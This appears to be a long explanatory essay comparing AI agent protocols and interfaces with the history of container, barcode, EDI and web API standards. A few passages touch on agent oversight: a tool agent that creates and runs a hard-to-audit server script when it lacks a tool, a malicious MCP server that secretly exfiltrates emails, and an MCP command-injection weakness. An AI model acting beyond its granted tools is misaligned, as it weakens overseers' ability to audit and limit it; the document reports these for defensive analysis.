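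Tools written by AI don't always work so well. Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, compared website tools written by people with those written by AI. The human-made tools, which sent requests directly to the site, raised GPT-5's success on a standard set of web tasks from 36.5 to 49.9 percent and also helped the other four models. The AI-made tools, which mostly packaged sequences of clicks, gave consistent gains only to models weaker than the one that had written them. In one set-up with these tools, GPT-5's success rate fell from 52.9 to 50.9 percent. Agents using the human-made tools, however, took more steps than agents without them, because they had to search for the right tool among an average of 437 per site.

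Websites can also become easier for agents to use without offering an API. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026) found that redesigning pages for agents cut the average number of steps from 9.31 to 6.49 and the tokens sent to the models by 19 to 40 percent. This is close to what Marro and Torr propose.

### Permission and checking

Defenders of structured calls also argue, apart from price, that software can check these calls before they run. Suppose an agent is about to withhold $400 from an invoice payment. A structured call includes the invoice number and the amount, so ordinary software can block any amount over $1,000. A mouse click doesn't include this information, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that its effect depends on the window's layout, the timing and other things that may not be visible. The paper recommends structured calls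 wherever their meaning and permissions are adequate, with the screen as a fallback and the same rules and records for both.

An agent's permissions are also harder to limit on a website. An agent that logs in as the clerk can usually do whatever the clerk can do. Marro and Torr note that APIs commonly come with permissions and limits on the number of requests, while web pages have no standard way to specify which actions an agent may take.

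A narrow set of tools doesn't guarantee control either. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, Bechard's tool agent had no tool for the data it needed, so it created and ran a script on the server, which was harder to audit. Bechard and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what the agent's account can do, whatever method it uses.

### Where the interface decides the result

An agent cannot complete a task through an interface that lacks an operation the task needs. Neither better reading skills nor a common message format would have made up for ServiceNow's missing ordering tool. The browser is the fallback that covers the most tasks, because companies have to give their staff some way to do the work. When two interfaces offered the same operations, capable models mostly had similar success rates in the 2026 experiments, but costs differed greatly.

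Those costs can still decide whether anyone automates the task. If settling a small dispute automatically saves the furniture maker $2, it is worth running an agent that costs $0.15 but not one that costs $3.29. This matters most for the small, frequent jobs that, on the hopeful view, will be automated once connections are cheap.

The best-value agent in Bechard's experiment used three APIs from different makers, with no shared record format. It needed only an address and a login for each, and worked out the rest. This is good evidence that a capable agent can do without a common format, but it also shows the value of an interface made for software. The case for a common protocol then depends more on finding services, granting permission and keeping records than on translating between formats. Bechard's agents worked on test systems with logins already in place, so the experiment did not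 cover the furniture maker's harder problem of getting another company to give its agent access.

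## How fast the container spread and when it cut costs

Container ships took ten years to enter international trade, and US freight rates showed little sign of the savings until the late 1970s, more than twenty years after the Ideal-X first sailed. But trade in goods that could be shipped in containers grew much sooner. This timing matters for forecasts about agents because some of the container's gains came before there was a standard, while others came long after it, once labor contracts, laws and customers' warehouses had changed.

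### The first ten years

The Ideal-X was a Second World War tanker with a strengthened deck, and cranes designed for other work lifted its containers aboard. The first crane designed for containers started work in January 1959. According to *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015), it could load a 40,000-pound box every three minutes, or 400 tons an hour, more than 40 times the rate of a gang of dockworkers. By the early 1960s, US lines ran regular container services to Puerto Rico, Hawaii and Alaska. Australia followed on its domestic routes in 1964.

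Container shipping did not need a common standard at first, because each shipping line controlled its own boxes from end to end. In *The Standardized Container*, Egyedi calls the container a "gateway technology", a device or convention that lets separate systems work together. A dedicated gateway links a few particular systems, while a generic one is open to any system that follows the standard. The container was a dedicated gateway for its first ten years, much like custom code that connects one AI assistant to one sales database.

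The arrangement was awkward for customers. *Diffusion of Containerization* (Rua, 2014) points out that a factory that exported in Sea-Land's 35-foot boxes and received parts in Matson's 24-foot ones could not use one line's boxes for the other's cargo. One large customer complained that it had to send each empty box back promptly and then wait a day or more for the same line to deliver another empty one, and the two boxes sometimes passed each other on the way.

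### Agreeing on a size

A committee of the American Standards Association began work on a common container size in 1958. Road rules determined the width, 8 feet, and the committee settled on a height of 8 feet the next year. Length was harder to agree on, because each proposal suited different existing equipment. The 40-foot box matched the longest closed wagon that US railways could then move. West Coast operators such as Matson wanted 12 and 24 feet. Sea-Land's 35-foot box matched the longest truck trailer that every state allowed. When several states raised their limit to 40 feet in 1959, the committee dropped the 35-foot box, and in 1961 it chose lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet.

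Sea-Land and Matson, the two companies that knew most about containers, had therefore lost the contest over the American standard. They still handled 70 percent of US container traffic in 1965, when the standard was finally published, and neither accepted it. The Federal Maritime Board had announced that only ships designed for the standard sizes could receive construction subsidies. Egyedi reports that Sea-Land and Matson lobbied against this rule and that Congress changed the law so that the standard sizes got no preference. By contrast, MCP and A2A each began as one company's design and later passed to a neutral body.

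The international talks started in September 1960, when the United States proposed a similar program to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its new committee decided to standardize how containers fit and perform, but not what they are made of. This ended an argument between Americans, who used aluminum, and Europeans, who used steel. European delegates proposed a smaller box that their national railways already used. But US roads had the tighter size limits, so a box legal there would be legal in Europe too, and the committee accepted the American sizes in 1962.

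The next dispute was over the container's width. In 1963 the Dutch delegation proposed widening it from 2,438 to 2,500 millimeters to use the full width that most of Europe allowed. Most of continental Western Europe agreed, but the United States, Britain and Japan would accept the wider box only if it was no more than 30 feet long. The Europeans wanted the 40-foot length because they expected much more cargo, so they gave up the extra width.

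Also in 1963, Sea-Land released its patent on the corner fitting, which let the committees base a common fitting on its design. According to Bernhofen and colleagues, ISO adopted the lengths in 1964 and settled strength and lifting requirements in 1965. Rua dates the standard's approval to 1967. Both 1965 and 1967 are defensible because the agreement came in parts. The first transatlantic container services began in 1966.

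### What followed the standard

The first big user after 1965 was the US military, which had little need for the standard because one company, McLean's, carried its supplies. Military leaders doubted that containers would work in Vietnam, but McLean persuaded them, and by 1970 half the military cargo on the most important routes traveled in containers. In *The World the Box Made*, the introduction to the history *The Box*, Levinson (2016) credits this success with persuading the world of the container's potential. The ships returned from Vietnam with empty containers, and this spare capacity helped spread container use in East Asia.

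Leasing companies, by contrast, depended on the standard. They could buy boxes in bulk once they knew that many shipping lines could use them, and customers could rent boxes as needed. The standard also let railways and ships carry each other's containers. European railways set up a joint company for this in 1967, and a year later landlocked Austria and Switzerland were sending boxes by rail to foreign ports. The port of Rotterdam handled the equivalent of 150,000 twenty-foot containers in 1968 and 1,107,000 in 1974.

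US shipowners, terminal operators and ports then spent $7.5 billion on ships, containers and port facilities between 1968 and 1973. Worldwide spending had reached $76 billion by 1986, according to a passage of Levinson's book quoted by Danny Reviews. A common container size made this spending less risky, because a port could expect its cranes to fit the next shipping line's containers, but it didn't make the cranes cheaper.

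Containers suited the cranes from the start, but they were too big for many customers. For years, container lines accepted only full boxes, so a small manufacturer had to save up enough goods to fill one. Lines began to offer shared containers, which combine several firms' goods, only in the 1980s, and at first the service was infrequent and extremely expensive.

### Ports first, cargo later

Rua used shipping yearbooks and port records to measure the availability and use of containers from 1956 to 2008. Rua counted a country as an adopter from the year its first container port opened. Half the countries had adopted containers within 20 years, compared with 35 years for trucks, 42 for air freight, 44 for cars and 79 for freight railways. By 1983 almost 90 percent of countries had a container port.

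Container use grew more slowly. Rua measured it as the share of general cargo, which excludes oil, grain, ore and similar goods, that traveled in containers. The share rose slowly in the 1970s and faster from the end of that decade, when half the countries already had a container port. Coşar and Demir (2018) note in *Shipping inside the Box*, using Rua's figures, that it reached 70 percent only in the mid-2000s.

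The date a country adopted containers depends on the definition of adoption. Rua places Ecuador, Nigeria and Peru among the adopters before 1971. Bernhofen and colleagues, who also worked from the industry's yearbooks, date their adoption to 1978, 1974 and 1975 respectively. Rua looked for the first mention of working container facilities, while Bernhofen and colleagues looked for the first recorded use, which may explain part of the gap.

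Some big trading countries switched much faster than the average. In Britain, containers carried about 20 percent of suitable goods in 1967 and about 80 percent in 1973. In Japan, the share rose from 20 percent in 1970 to over 80 percent by the late 1970s. These figures are higher than Rua's because they count only goods that German engineers judged suitable for containers in a 1968 study. A country that traded heavily with other early adopters could move most of its suitable cargo into containers in under ten years.

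Rua's explanation for the general delay starts with a firm's fixed costs. Suppose containers save a furniture exporter $50 a ton but require $20,000 a year in extra storage, stock-keeping and administration. They are worth using only if the firm ships more than 400 tons a year. If leasing and shared containers cut the extra cost to $5,000, the threshold drops to 100 tons. Large exporters therefore switch first, and smaller ones follow as the fixed cost falls. Rua attributes this fall to the container standard, leasing, shared containers, competition among logistics firms, and new tools such as barcode scanning.

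The other part of the explanation is the size of the network. A container port does little for a country's foreign trade if its trading partners don't have one, and each new port raises the traffic those partners can expect if they build their own. Poor countries that traded a lot with early adopters often built early too. Excluding oil exporters, a country whose share of trade with the United States was 10 percentage points higher was nearly twice as likely to adopt containers in a given year, although this estimate is imprecise.

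Rua tested both parts of the explanation with data from 74 countries. When the share of a country's trading partners with container ports rose by 36 percentage points, its own use of containers rose by more than 210 percent. That would more than triple it, which is impossible for a country at the sample's average of 51 percent, so the estimate is better evidence that partners mattered than of exactly how much. The total number of container ports in the network had no clear effect. Countries with longer railways also used containers more, and Rua treats railways as a sign of low fixed costs, because they make it easier to move a box inland. (The paper's abstract states this result backwards, saying that use rises with fixed costs.)

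### The loading cost and the freight bill

McLean famously estimated that containers cut the cost of loading from $5.83 a ton to 16 cents. INFORMS (2008), a professional society for operations research, says that savings this large "redefined the supply chain". But loading was only part of the customer's bill. A 1964 study broke down the cost of sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, France, before containers. Port costs made up 48.7 percent, the ocean crossing 24.4 percent, and land transport the rest. If all port costs had fallen by 97 percent, as McLean estimated for loading, and every company had passed on the full saving, the customer's bill would have fallen by 47 percent.

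Hummels (2007), in *Transportation Costs and International Trade in the Second Era of Globalization*, found that ocean shipping in the 2000s still cost nearly as much, relative to the value of the goods, as it had in the 1950s. Rates changed little between 1952 and 1970, then rose substantially until the mid-1980s. Hummels estimated that doubling the share of trade in containers cut shipping costs by 3 to 13 percent, but increases in other costs, particularly fuel after the oil shocks of the 1970s, largely cancelled out the savings.

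That left open what happened when containers first arrived, because representative official figures for US imports begin only in 1974. Bridgman (2021), in *Why Containerization Didn’t Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First*, filled the gap with a little-used government series for 1965 to 1973. It compares the value of imports on arrival, including freight and insurance, with their value at the foreign port:

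```text
freight rate = (value on arrival ÷ value at the foreign port) − 1
```

Freight added an average of 10 percent to the value of US imports in 1965 and 6.7 percent in 1973. Most of the drop came between 1965 and 1966, before containers carried much of America's foreign trade. The rate was flat from 1967 to 1972, even though the containerized share of general cargo at the Port of New York and New Jersey rose from 14 to 31 percent in the first three of those years.

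Freight rates fell less between 1966 and 1970 for goods that fit in containers than for goods that don't, which is further evidence against the container having cut rates in those years. Rates on clothing hardly moved, while those on petroleum, which travels in tankers, fell considerably. The series covers imports by air and land as well as by sea, but about two thirds of imports by value came by water in the 1970s, so a large fall in ocean rates should have shown up in it.

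Bridgman then looked at the docks, where the container changed the work most. The table shows changes at the Port of New York and New Jersey between 1966 and 1975, with costs adjusted for inflation.

| Measure | Change, 1966–75 |
|---|---|
| Cargo handled per hour of work | +136% |
| Wages per ton | −45% |
| Total labor cost per ton, including benefits | −14% |
| Fall in labor cost per ton expected under perfect competition | −58% |

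Productivity rose enormously, and wages per ton fell nearly as much as they would have in a competitive market. But employers had agreed to compensate dockworkers for lost work, including with a guaranteed annual income, and these benefits used up most of the savings. On the Pacific coast, labor costs fell further, though by less than the rise in productivity would have implied.

Customers could do little about this because ports had market power. Opening a rival port nearby takes a suitable harbor and a lot of money, and on each coast a single union represented the dockworkers in every port. Ports and shipping lines also had to pay for the new cranes, yards and ships. Bridgman thinks shipping costs may even have risen at first.

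Freight rates on US imports fell by only 0.3 percentage points from 1967 to 1973, but by 2.4 points from 1973 to 1988. Bridgman says containers played a large part in the later fall, as the dockworkers with guaranteed incomes retired and the payments ended. In the same period, the United States loosened its rules on trucking and railways, and the Shipping Act of 1984 helped customers negotiate lower rates. Levinson judged the resulting savings impossible to calculate but "extremely large" (quoted in Danny Reviews). Bridgman does not separate the effect of deregulation from that of the container, so the delay is better established than the reason it ended.

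### What a container saves once the system exists

Coşar and Demir estimated the saving from a later and much more detailed source, the customs records of 27,241 Turkish exporters in 2013. They compared how much the same firm sold by container and by break-bulk (cargo loaded piece by piece), across products and destinations. From this they worked out how the cost per unit of goods changes with distance. With their figures rounded, the result is:

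```text
container cost ÷ break-bulk cost = 1.27 × (distance in km)^(−0.05)
```

The 1.27 means that a container costs more than break-bulk to start moving, and the small negative power means that each extra kilometer adds less to its cost. The two cost the same at about 100 kilometers, and at 1,000 kilometers the container is about 10 percent cheaper. At 10,400 kilometers, the median distance between countries, Coşar and Demir put the saving at 16 to 22 percent.

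These savings leave out the fixed costs of using containers, which are an estimated 40 to 100 percent higher than those of break-bulk. This helps explain why about a third of Turkish exporters shipped nothing in containers in 2013, although every international port in Turkey had a container terminal. Containers carried only 41 percent of the country's seaborne general cargo exports by weight. Container use varied more between firms than between products or destinations, and larger exporters used containers more. Rua's account of the 1970s therefore still seems to apply more than half a century after the Ideal-X sailed.

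The estimate depends on an assumption about how readily buyers switch between suppliers. Under a different assumption, the saving between China and the United States falls from 22 to about 13 percent. Coşar and Demir also inferred most costs from what firms sold, not from their freight bills. More importantly, they compared two ways of shipping in 2013, after ports, trucks and warehouses had had decades to adapt to containers. A saving of 16 to 22 percent in 2013 is therefore consistent with Bridgman's finding of no saving in 1970.

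### How much trade the container created

World trade grew from $0.45 trillion in the early 1960s to $3.4 trillion in 1990, after adjusting for inflation. To estimate how much containers contributed, Bernhofen and colleagues used data on trade between 157 countries in about 500 product groups, at seven dates from 1962 to 1990. They treated a pair of countries as containerized once both had a container port or railway terminal, and compared trade growth in these pairs with growth in pairs that weren't yet containerized. They controlled for anything that affected all of one country's trade, or all trade in one product, in a given period.

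Among 22 rich countries, trade between two countries that had both adopted containers was an estimated 1,240 percent higher after 15 years, or more than 13 times as large. For all countries, the estimated increase was 900 percent. By the same method, a free-trade agreement raised trade among the rich countries by 68 percent.

Bernhofen and colleagues warn against reading these figures as cause and effect. In the sample of all countries, trade between the pairs that later containerized was already growing faster before they did. Among rich countries, the main analysis found no such earlier difference, but some alternative versions did. Rich countries also offer few comparisons, because all but Iceland had container facilities by 1972. The method gives equal weight to each product traded between two countries, and the median flow was worth only $78,000 a year. A flow that small can easily grow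 13-fold with little effect on total world trade, which grew about 7.5-fold.

Bernhofen and colleagues' other method compares goods within the containerized pairs. If the container itself mattered, trade in goods that fit in a box should have grown faster than trade in goods that don't. Using the German engineers' list to separate the two groups, they found a difference of 17.4 percent among rich countries, which appeared within five years. For all countries, the difference was about 14 percent and took five to fifteen years to appear. They consider this comparison the more credible evidence of cause and effect because trade in the two groups had been growing at similar rates before containerization.

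Correcting the list with US data from 2003 raised the difference among rich countries to as much as 85 percent after ten years. But the corrected list classifies goods partly by how they traveled decades later, and firms may have worked hardest to containerize the products whose trade was growing fastest. The original list, made in 1968, avoids that problem.

The estimates of 17 percent and 1,240 percent differ partly because the methods detect different effects. The smaller one comes from comparing goods that fit in a container with goods that don't, which misses any benefit they share, such as better railways and larger ports. The larger one comes from comparing countries, which includes those shared benefits. A country that opened its first container terminal usually went on to change its ships, trains, trucks and record-keeping, so the larger estimate covers the whole transport system,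 along with whatever else was speeding up trade at the time.

Neither figure measures the effect of the standard alone. ISO's container sizes became available to every country at about the same time, so there is no group of countries without the standard to compare with the rest.

### How trade grew before freight got cheaper

Bridgman's main explanation is tariffs. The Kennedy Round, an international agreement that took effect between 1967 and 1972, cut tariffs most on manufactured goods, most of which fit in containers. From 1967 to 1973, tariffs fell by 5.6 percentage points and US freight rates barely moved. From 1973 to 1988, tariffs fell by 3.3 points and freight rates by 2.4. US goods exports, relative to the country's output of goods, grew by about a third in each period. On these figures, tariff cuts account for most of the early growth, and cheaper freight helped only later.

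The Kennedy Round may also affect the 17.4 percent estimate, because its tariff cuts could have raised trade only in goods that fit in a container. Bernhofen and colleagues find it hard to think of anything besides containerization that would have done this. Their controls would remove the effect of a tariff cut that applied equally to all trade in a product, but would not fully remove the effect of one that only some importing countries made.

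Freight rates also leave out several things that containers improved from the start. In 1972 the consulting firm McKinsey compared shipping from Britain and continental Europe before and after containerization, and Bernhofen and colleagues collected its figures.

| Measure | 1965 | 1970–71 |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo handled per hour of dock labor | 1.7 tons | 30 tons |
| Time from Europe to Australia | 70 days | 34 days |
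| Insurance, Australia–Europe | £0.24 per ton | £0.04 per ton |
| Cost of money tied up in goods, Hamburg–Sydney | £2 per ton | £1 per ton |

Insurance became cheaper because cargo was harder to steal and workers handled it less. Companies also paid less to finance their goods because they had to do so for half as long. Together these savings came to £1.20 a ton, or 2 percent of the value of cargo worth about £60 a ton. An importer would have saved this much even if the shipping line charged the same as before.

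Trade responds strongly to cost, so even a saving of 2 percent can matter. In the model Bridgman uses, a 1 percent fall in the delivered cost of goods raises exports by about 7 percent. A 2 percent fall would therefore raise them by about 15 percent, close to what Bernhofen and colleagues found when they compared goods. The match is partly luck. The route from Europe to Australia is one of the longest, so savings on other routes would have been smaller, and Bridgman chose the strength of the response to fit US exports. Still, the calculation shows that trade in goods shipped in containers could have grown by that much without any fall in freight rates.

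Under the same model, the 1,240 percent increase looks far too large to come from shipping costs alone. If freight cost 10 percent of the value of imports, as it did in 1965, making it free would only about double trade. A 13-fold increase would require delivered costs to fall by about 31 percent. The rest would have to come from lower tariffs, faster growth that was already under way, or changes in how companies organized production.

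Those changes in production were probably important but harder to date. When cargo moved piece by piece, a manufacturer couldn't rely on parts from overseas to arrive on time, so it kept large stocks or bought nearby. Princeton Info's *Thinking Out of the Box* describes how containers and computers together made deliveries predictable enough for companies to make each component wherever it was cheapest. That required new suppliers, factories and ways of tracking stock. Forecasters in the 1960s mostly did not foresee this change, because they assumed that existing trade would simply move into containers gradually. In the late 1950s the Harvard economist Benjamin Chinitz predicted that changes in transport costs would not affect New York's clothing makers.

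## What barcodes, data exchange and web interfaces did for earlier automation

An agent protocol sets the form of a message, so some earlier information standards are closer precedents than the container standard, which set the size of a box. Barcodes let shop computers identify products, electronic data interchange carried orders between companies, and web interfaces let one firm's programs use another's. Several of these took ten years or more to come into wide use, even though none needed new ports or ships.

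### Barcodes came before scanners

A committee of food manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers created the Universal Product Code, the barcode on American groceries, without government involvement. Basker and Simcoe (2020) report in *Upstream, Downstream* that its designers expected shops to get most of the benefit and suppliers to bear much of the cost. Manufacturers joined partly because they feared that each large grocery chain would otherwise demand its own symbols. The code had ten digits. A central council assigned each manufacturer the first five, and the manufacturer assigned the other five to its products. The shop's computer supplied the price.

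Barcodes spread faster on packaging than scanners did in stores. By mid-1975 half the goods in a supermarket, by volume, carried a barcode, but only thirty stores scanned them at the checkout. A year later 4,412 manufacturers had registered for codes, but there were only 78 scanner installations. Registering cost a manufacturer between a couple of hundred dollars and a little over $10,000, depending on its revenue, while a scanning system for a large supermarket cost about $300,000 in 1982 prices.

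The council had estimated that the system would sustain itself once 75 percent of grocery labels had a barcode and 8,000 supermarkets had scanners. More than 90 percent of grocery products had a barcode by 1980. Stores started buying scanners faster around 1981, and by 1984 there were about 10,000 installations, in roughly 8 percent of US grocery stores. These stores were presumably among the largest, so their share of sales must have been higher than 8 percent.

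Other retailers followed. Kmart required its clothing suppliers to put a barcode on every item from 1983, and Walmart did the same from 1987. Barcode registrations by manufacturers clustered in 1983.

Basker and Simcoe studied about 779,300 manufacturing firms from 1975 to 1992 to find out whether manufacturers registered for barcodes in response to shops with scanners. They had few records of which shops had scanners, so they measured registration among other manufacturers that sold through the same shops. If many makers of salad dressing and magazines have registered, for example, the shops that also sell canned vegetables probably scan or soon will. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure roughly doubled a manufacturer's chance of registering in a given year, from 0.34 to 0.67 percent. Registration by other manufacturers in the same postal area made no difference, which suggests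 that firms weren't just copying their neighbors.

Basker and Simcoe then matched each manufacturer that registered with one of similar prior size and growth rate that didn't. After registration, employment rose by about 13 percent and revenue by about 10 percent compared with the matched firms. Employment jumped by 10 percent in the first year alone, too fast for a barcode to have transformed the factory. Basker and Simcoe think it equally likely that a big order from a retailer came first and the manufacturer registered to fill it. They found no gain in manufacturers' productivity.

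Labor productivity in grocery stores rose by an estimated 4.5 percent in the first years after they installed a scanner, according to an earlier study by Basker that Basker and Simcoe cite. Stores that sold more packaged goods gained more, because fresh produce rarely had a barcode at the time.

What the shops sold changed later and more slowly. Scanners made it cheaper to keep track of a large range of goods, and manufacturers that had registered became more likely to launch new brands. Ten years after registration, they were 13 percentage points more likely than matched firms to register a trademark in a given year. The average for all manufacturers was 1.6 percent a year. Registering firms may have been more inventive anyway, but the gradual rise fits a change that depended on shops reorganizing their stock.

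### Orders between companies

In electronic data interchange (EDI), one company's computer sends an order, invoice or delivery notice in an agreed format, and another company's computer reads it without anyone retyping it. Like A2A, EDI connects companies that each run their own software.

The car maker Chrysler was one of the heaviest users. In the early 1990s, 1,600 outside suppliers sent materials to its assembly plants, and the system handled some 17 million transactions a year, according to the University of Houston's *Chrysler in the 1990's*. The University of Houston's *Implementing EDI under Suspicions of Coercion* reports that by 1989 Chrysler required its suppliers to use X12, the American standard for these messages.

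Mukhopadhyay, Kekre and Kalathur (1995), in *Business Value of Information Technology*, used about ten years of records from Chrysler's assembly centers to measure how much the company saved through electronic data exchange. They controlled for other factors that affect a plant's costs, such as model mix, part complexity and engineering changes. Better information saved about $60 per vehicle. Preparing and sending documents electronically brought the total savings to more than $100 per vehicle, or $220 million a year across the company.

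A saving of $100 on a car that sells for $15,000 is two thirds of 1 percent of the price, which is significant for a car maker but far from transforming the industry. The saving also accompanied a change in how the plants worked. The University of Houston reports that Chrysler cut the stock held at its plants from five days' worth to 48 hours' worth, reducing inventory by more than $1 billion. Fast messages make such small stocks less risky, but Chrysler still had to reorganize its deliveries to benefit. The study covers Chrysler's savings but not what the system cost or saved its suppliers.

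Further down the supply chain, progress was much slower. In 1985 the head of the Automotive Industry Action Group, the trade body that set the industry's communication standards, predicted that car companies would be "virtually paperless by 1988". About thirteen years later, WardsAuto reported that car makers' purchase orders to their direct suppliers had been fully electronic as early as 1990, but that most direct suppliers still had no electronic link to their own suppliers. News of a production schedule change took four to six weeks to reach the bottom of the chain.

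Many suppliers with EDI used it for what the trade body's Nancy Malo called "rip and read". They received an order electronically, printed it and had somebody type it into another system. Suppliers also put barcode labels on car parts, as Chrysler had demanded in 1981, but often nobody scanned them at either end. Counting connected suppliers or labeled boxes would therefore have overstated how much work had been automated.

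A trial in the 1990s linked Ford, Chrysler and General Motors with the seat maker Johnson Controls and twelve suppliers from four tiers of the supply chain. Schedule changes reached the bottom tier in 11 to 13 days instead of more than a month, according to Just Auto's *Fully integrated supply chain management*. A trade body estimated that better communication throughout the chain could save $71 per car.

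Some of the delay came from approval procedures rather than technology. R-R Spring, a 34-employee company, supplied springs to one of Johnson Controls' suppliers. Its owner approved every transaction, and information could sit on the owner's desk for a week. The company shortened its lead time by two weeks when it adopted EDI and took the owner out of the process. WardsAuto doesn't separate the effects of the two changes, but EDI alone could not have eliminated the wait for the owner's approval.

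### Why small suppliers held back

For *Electronic Data Interchange and Small Organizations*, Iacovou, Benbasat and Dexter interviewed managers in the summer of 1993 at seven small suppliers to the government of British Columbia, which was planning to buy through EDI. Two suppliers already had EDI. The other five mostly saw it as a way to save time and paper, and some expected even less. The manager of a video and print company called it "a pain in the neck to implement" and feared that it would help smaller rivals win government work on price.

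Among these five firms, willingness to adopt depended mostly on how much they needed the government's business and little on how prepared they were. The two reluctant firms had good computer systems but made less than 8 percent of their sales to the government. The three willing firms had few computers and little money, but the government was an important customer. One was an engineering firm run by a single person who didn't own a fax machine.

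However, all five planned to run EDI on a separate computer, print the messages and process them by hand. Software for this cost a few hundred dollars, while connecting EDI to a firm's other systems could cost over $10,000. If a small hinge supplier gets 200 electronic orders a year and a clerk earning $30 an hour takes five minutes to retype each one, retyping costs $500 a year. A $10,000 connection would then take 20 years to pay for itself, and the supplier can keep the customer without it.

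One of the firms with EDI, an office furniture retailer, benefited from a more generous partner. The supplier of 60 percent of its products had paid for installation, maintenance and staff training. The retailer's salespeople could draw an office layout, and the software turned it into an order. The firm needed fewer order clerks and reported that the errors had disappeared.

Seven firms are too few to support a general rule, and five of them were describing their intentions. A larger survey of purchasing managers, *Empirical Test of an EDI Adoption Model*, found that outside pressure, readiness and expected benefits all predicted whether a firm intended to adopt EDI.

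A computer-use agent can do work such as retyping a printed order through the screen, and a coding agent might build the full connection for much less than $10,000. If the connection cost $1,000, the hinge supplier would recover the money in two years. Cheap software agents would remove one of the main reasons that small firms got so little from EDI, but they would not by themselves persuade an owner like R-R Spring's to stop approving every order.

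### Opening a company's software to outsiders

By the 2000s many companies were offering APIs over the web. A public API lets outside developers build on a company's data or services without negotiating for access, while a private one serves only the company's own programs. In 2002 Amazon opened an API that let other websites show its product listings, and more than 25,000 people used it in the first year. That same year Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, ordered every team to share data and functions only through APIs, and to design them so that outsiders could use them too.

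*How APIs Create Growth by Inverting the Firm* (Benzell, Hersh and Van Alstyne, 2023) tested whether this kind of opening pays. It compared the stock-market value of companies that opened public APIs with that of similar companies that didn't, before and after the opening. The companies with public APIs were worth an additional 12.9 percent after two years and 38.7 percent after sixteen, or about 2 percent a year over the longer period. A chart in *The Digital Revolution* (Benzell and Hersh, 2024) follows the two groups for five years before and after the opening.

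Companies that used APIs only internally showed no statistically significant gain in stock-market value. Among those with public APIs, the ones that attracted more outside developers grew faster. Benzell and colleagues conclude that the value came mainly from what outsiders built, not from smoother work inside the firm. If so, the furniture maker should not expect to gain much from connecting its own agent to its own accounts. But stock-market value is a poor measure of internal savings. If every furniture maker cuts its office costs by the same amount, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving share prices unchanged.

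The main difficulty is selection, because companies tend to open an API when they have something outsiders want to use, and such companies may have grown faster anyway. Matching each one with a firm of similar size and history doesn't guarantee that the two had similar prospects. Benzell and colleagues found effects of similar size among smaller listed companies and outside the technology industry, so the result doesn't depend only on very large technology companies like Amazon.

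Another test used technical problems with heavily connected APIs. When one of these APIs worked badly, other companies' APIs changed position in the network for reasons unrelated to those companies' own plans. A more central position raised a company's value. This is better evidence of cause and effect, but it covers only companies that already had APIs, so it doesn't show how much a typical company would gain by opening its first one.

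Mulesoft and Apigee, which sell software for managing APIs, partly funded the research, but not all of its findings favored APIs. Companies with public APIs became significantly more likely to suffer data breaches, while those with private APIs did not.

### The directory that nobody needed

Around 2000, the software industry had a plan for computers to find and use services by themselves. A format called SOAP carried the messages, and another called WSDL described the operations a service offered. A directory called Universal Description, Discovery and Integration (UDDI), which IBM, Microsoft and Ariba launched in 2000, listed companies and their services. In theory, a program buying hinges could search the directory, fetch a supplier's WSDL file and place an order, much as agents are now supposed to do with agent cards and tools.

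Automatic discovery of web services didn't happen on the open internet. IBM, Microsoft and SAP closed their public UDDI directory in January 2006. SOAP and WSDL remained in use for many years, mostly inside companies and between established partners, where programmers already knew which services they wanted.

The descriptions covered the format of the data but not what it meant. A WSDL file might specify that an operation called "getQuote" takes a piece of text and returns a number, but not whether the number was a share price or the cost of 400 hinges, or whether it included delivery. A program could search the UDDI directory by category and find links to technical documents, but it could use a service only if a programmer had already read the documents and written code for that type of service.

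Language models now provide much of that understanding, because they can usually distinguish a share price from the price of hinges. They still depend on an accurate description of the interface, because using an unfamiliar ordering system by trial and error could lead to the furniture maker buying 4,000 hinges by mistake.

Companies also had little reason to buy from a supplier they had found in an open directory. They wanted to know whether it would deliver, what its terms were and whom to call when something went wrong. An AI model can't settle this by reading the supplier's description, because a dishonest supplier can write a perfectly clear one. Something similar has already happened with MCP. *From TCP/IP to MCP* recounts how someone published an unofficial server for Postmark, an email service, built up users' trust over 15 versions, and then added code that secretly copied their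 emails to an outside address. The official MCP registry relies on its community to report bad entries and has put off checks such as scanning servers' code.

Models have therefore removed the obstacle specific to software but not the commercial one. This favors using agents between parties that already know each other. The furniture maker and its hinge supplier never needed UDDI to find each other because they already had a contract and a phone number.

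### What the internet had to add later

The internet's protocols became universal with little built-in security. In the 1970s their users were a small group of researchers who trusted one another, and messages carried no proof of where they came from. In 1988 a student's self-copying program disabled over 6,000 computers, thought to be about a tenth of those connected.

Fixing the protocols after people had adopted them was slow. Ordinary web pages traveled unencrypted, so anyone along the route could read or change them. The encrypted version, HTTPS, became a standard in 2000. For years websites used it mainly for financial transactions, because the payment card industry required it there. In 2017 half of the most popular websites still did not use it by default. Website owners had to buy a certificate and complete a setup that even experts found difficult, and they lost little by going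 without HTTPS.

*From TCP/IP to MCP* credits three changes with finally making web encryption normal. The service Let's Encrypt issued free certificates and made them easier to install. Browsers began to warn people about unencrypted pages. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

Improvements for which nothing similar happened are still not fully adopted. IPv6, a 1998 replacement for the internet's addressing system, reaches only around half of users. DNSSEC, a 2005 system for verifying website addresses, is still below 10% adoption. A company that adopts either one early pays for the switch but gets little benefit until others switch too.

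MCP has run into a small version of the same problem. Its first authorization method let a client register itself with a server automatically, and many developers set it up badly. A study cited in *From TCP/IP to MCP* found flaws in 96.6 percent of the servers it tested that used authorization. The protocol moved to a safer method in November 2025 but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would still work.

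In April 2026, OX Security reported another weakness. When an application starts an MCP server on the user's computer, the official software kits pass the start command to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker who could alter the command could run any program. One proposed fix would have stopped every existing server of this kind from starting until its developer updated it. Anthropic replied that the protocol assumes a trusted configuration and that the application's maker is therefore responsible for the safeguards.

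*From TCP/IP to MCP* claims that the conditions for a large backlog of security problems in MCP are present, but not that the backlog already exists. MCP's maintainers can still make sweeping changes, as they did when they dropped sessions in July 2026, and they have unusual power to do so. Two lead maintainers hold their positions for life, have the final word on the protocol, and are the only people who can propose changes to how it is governed.

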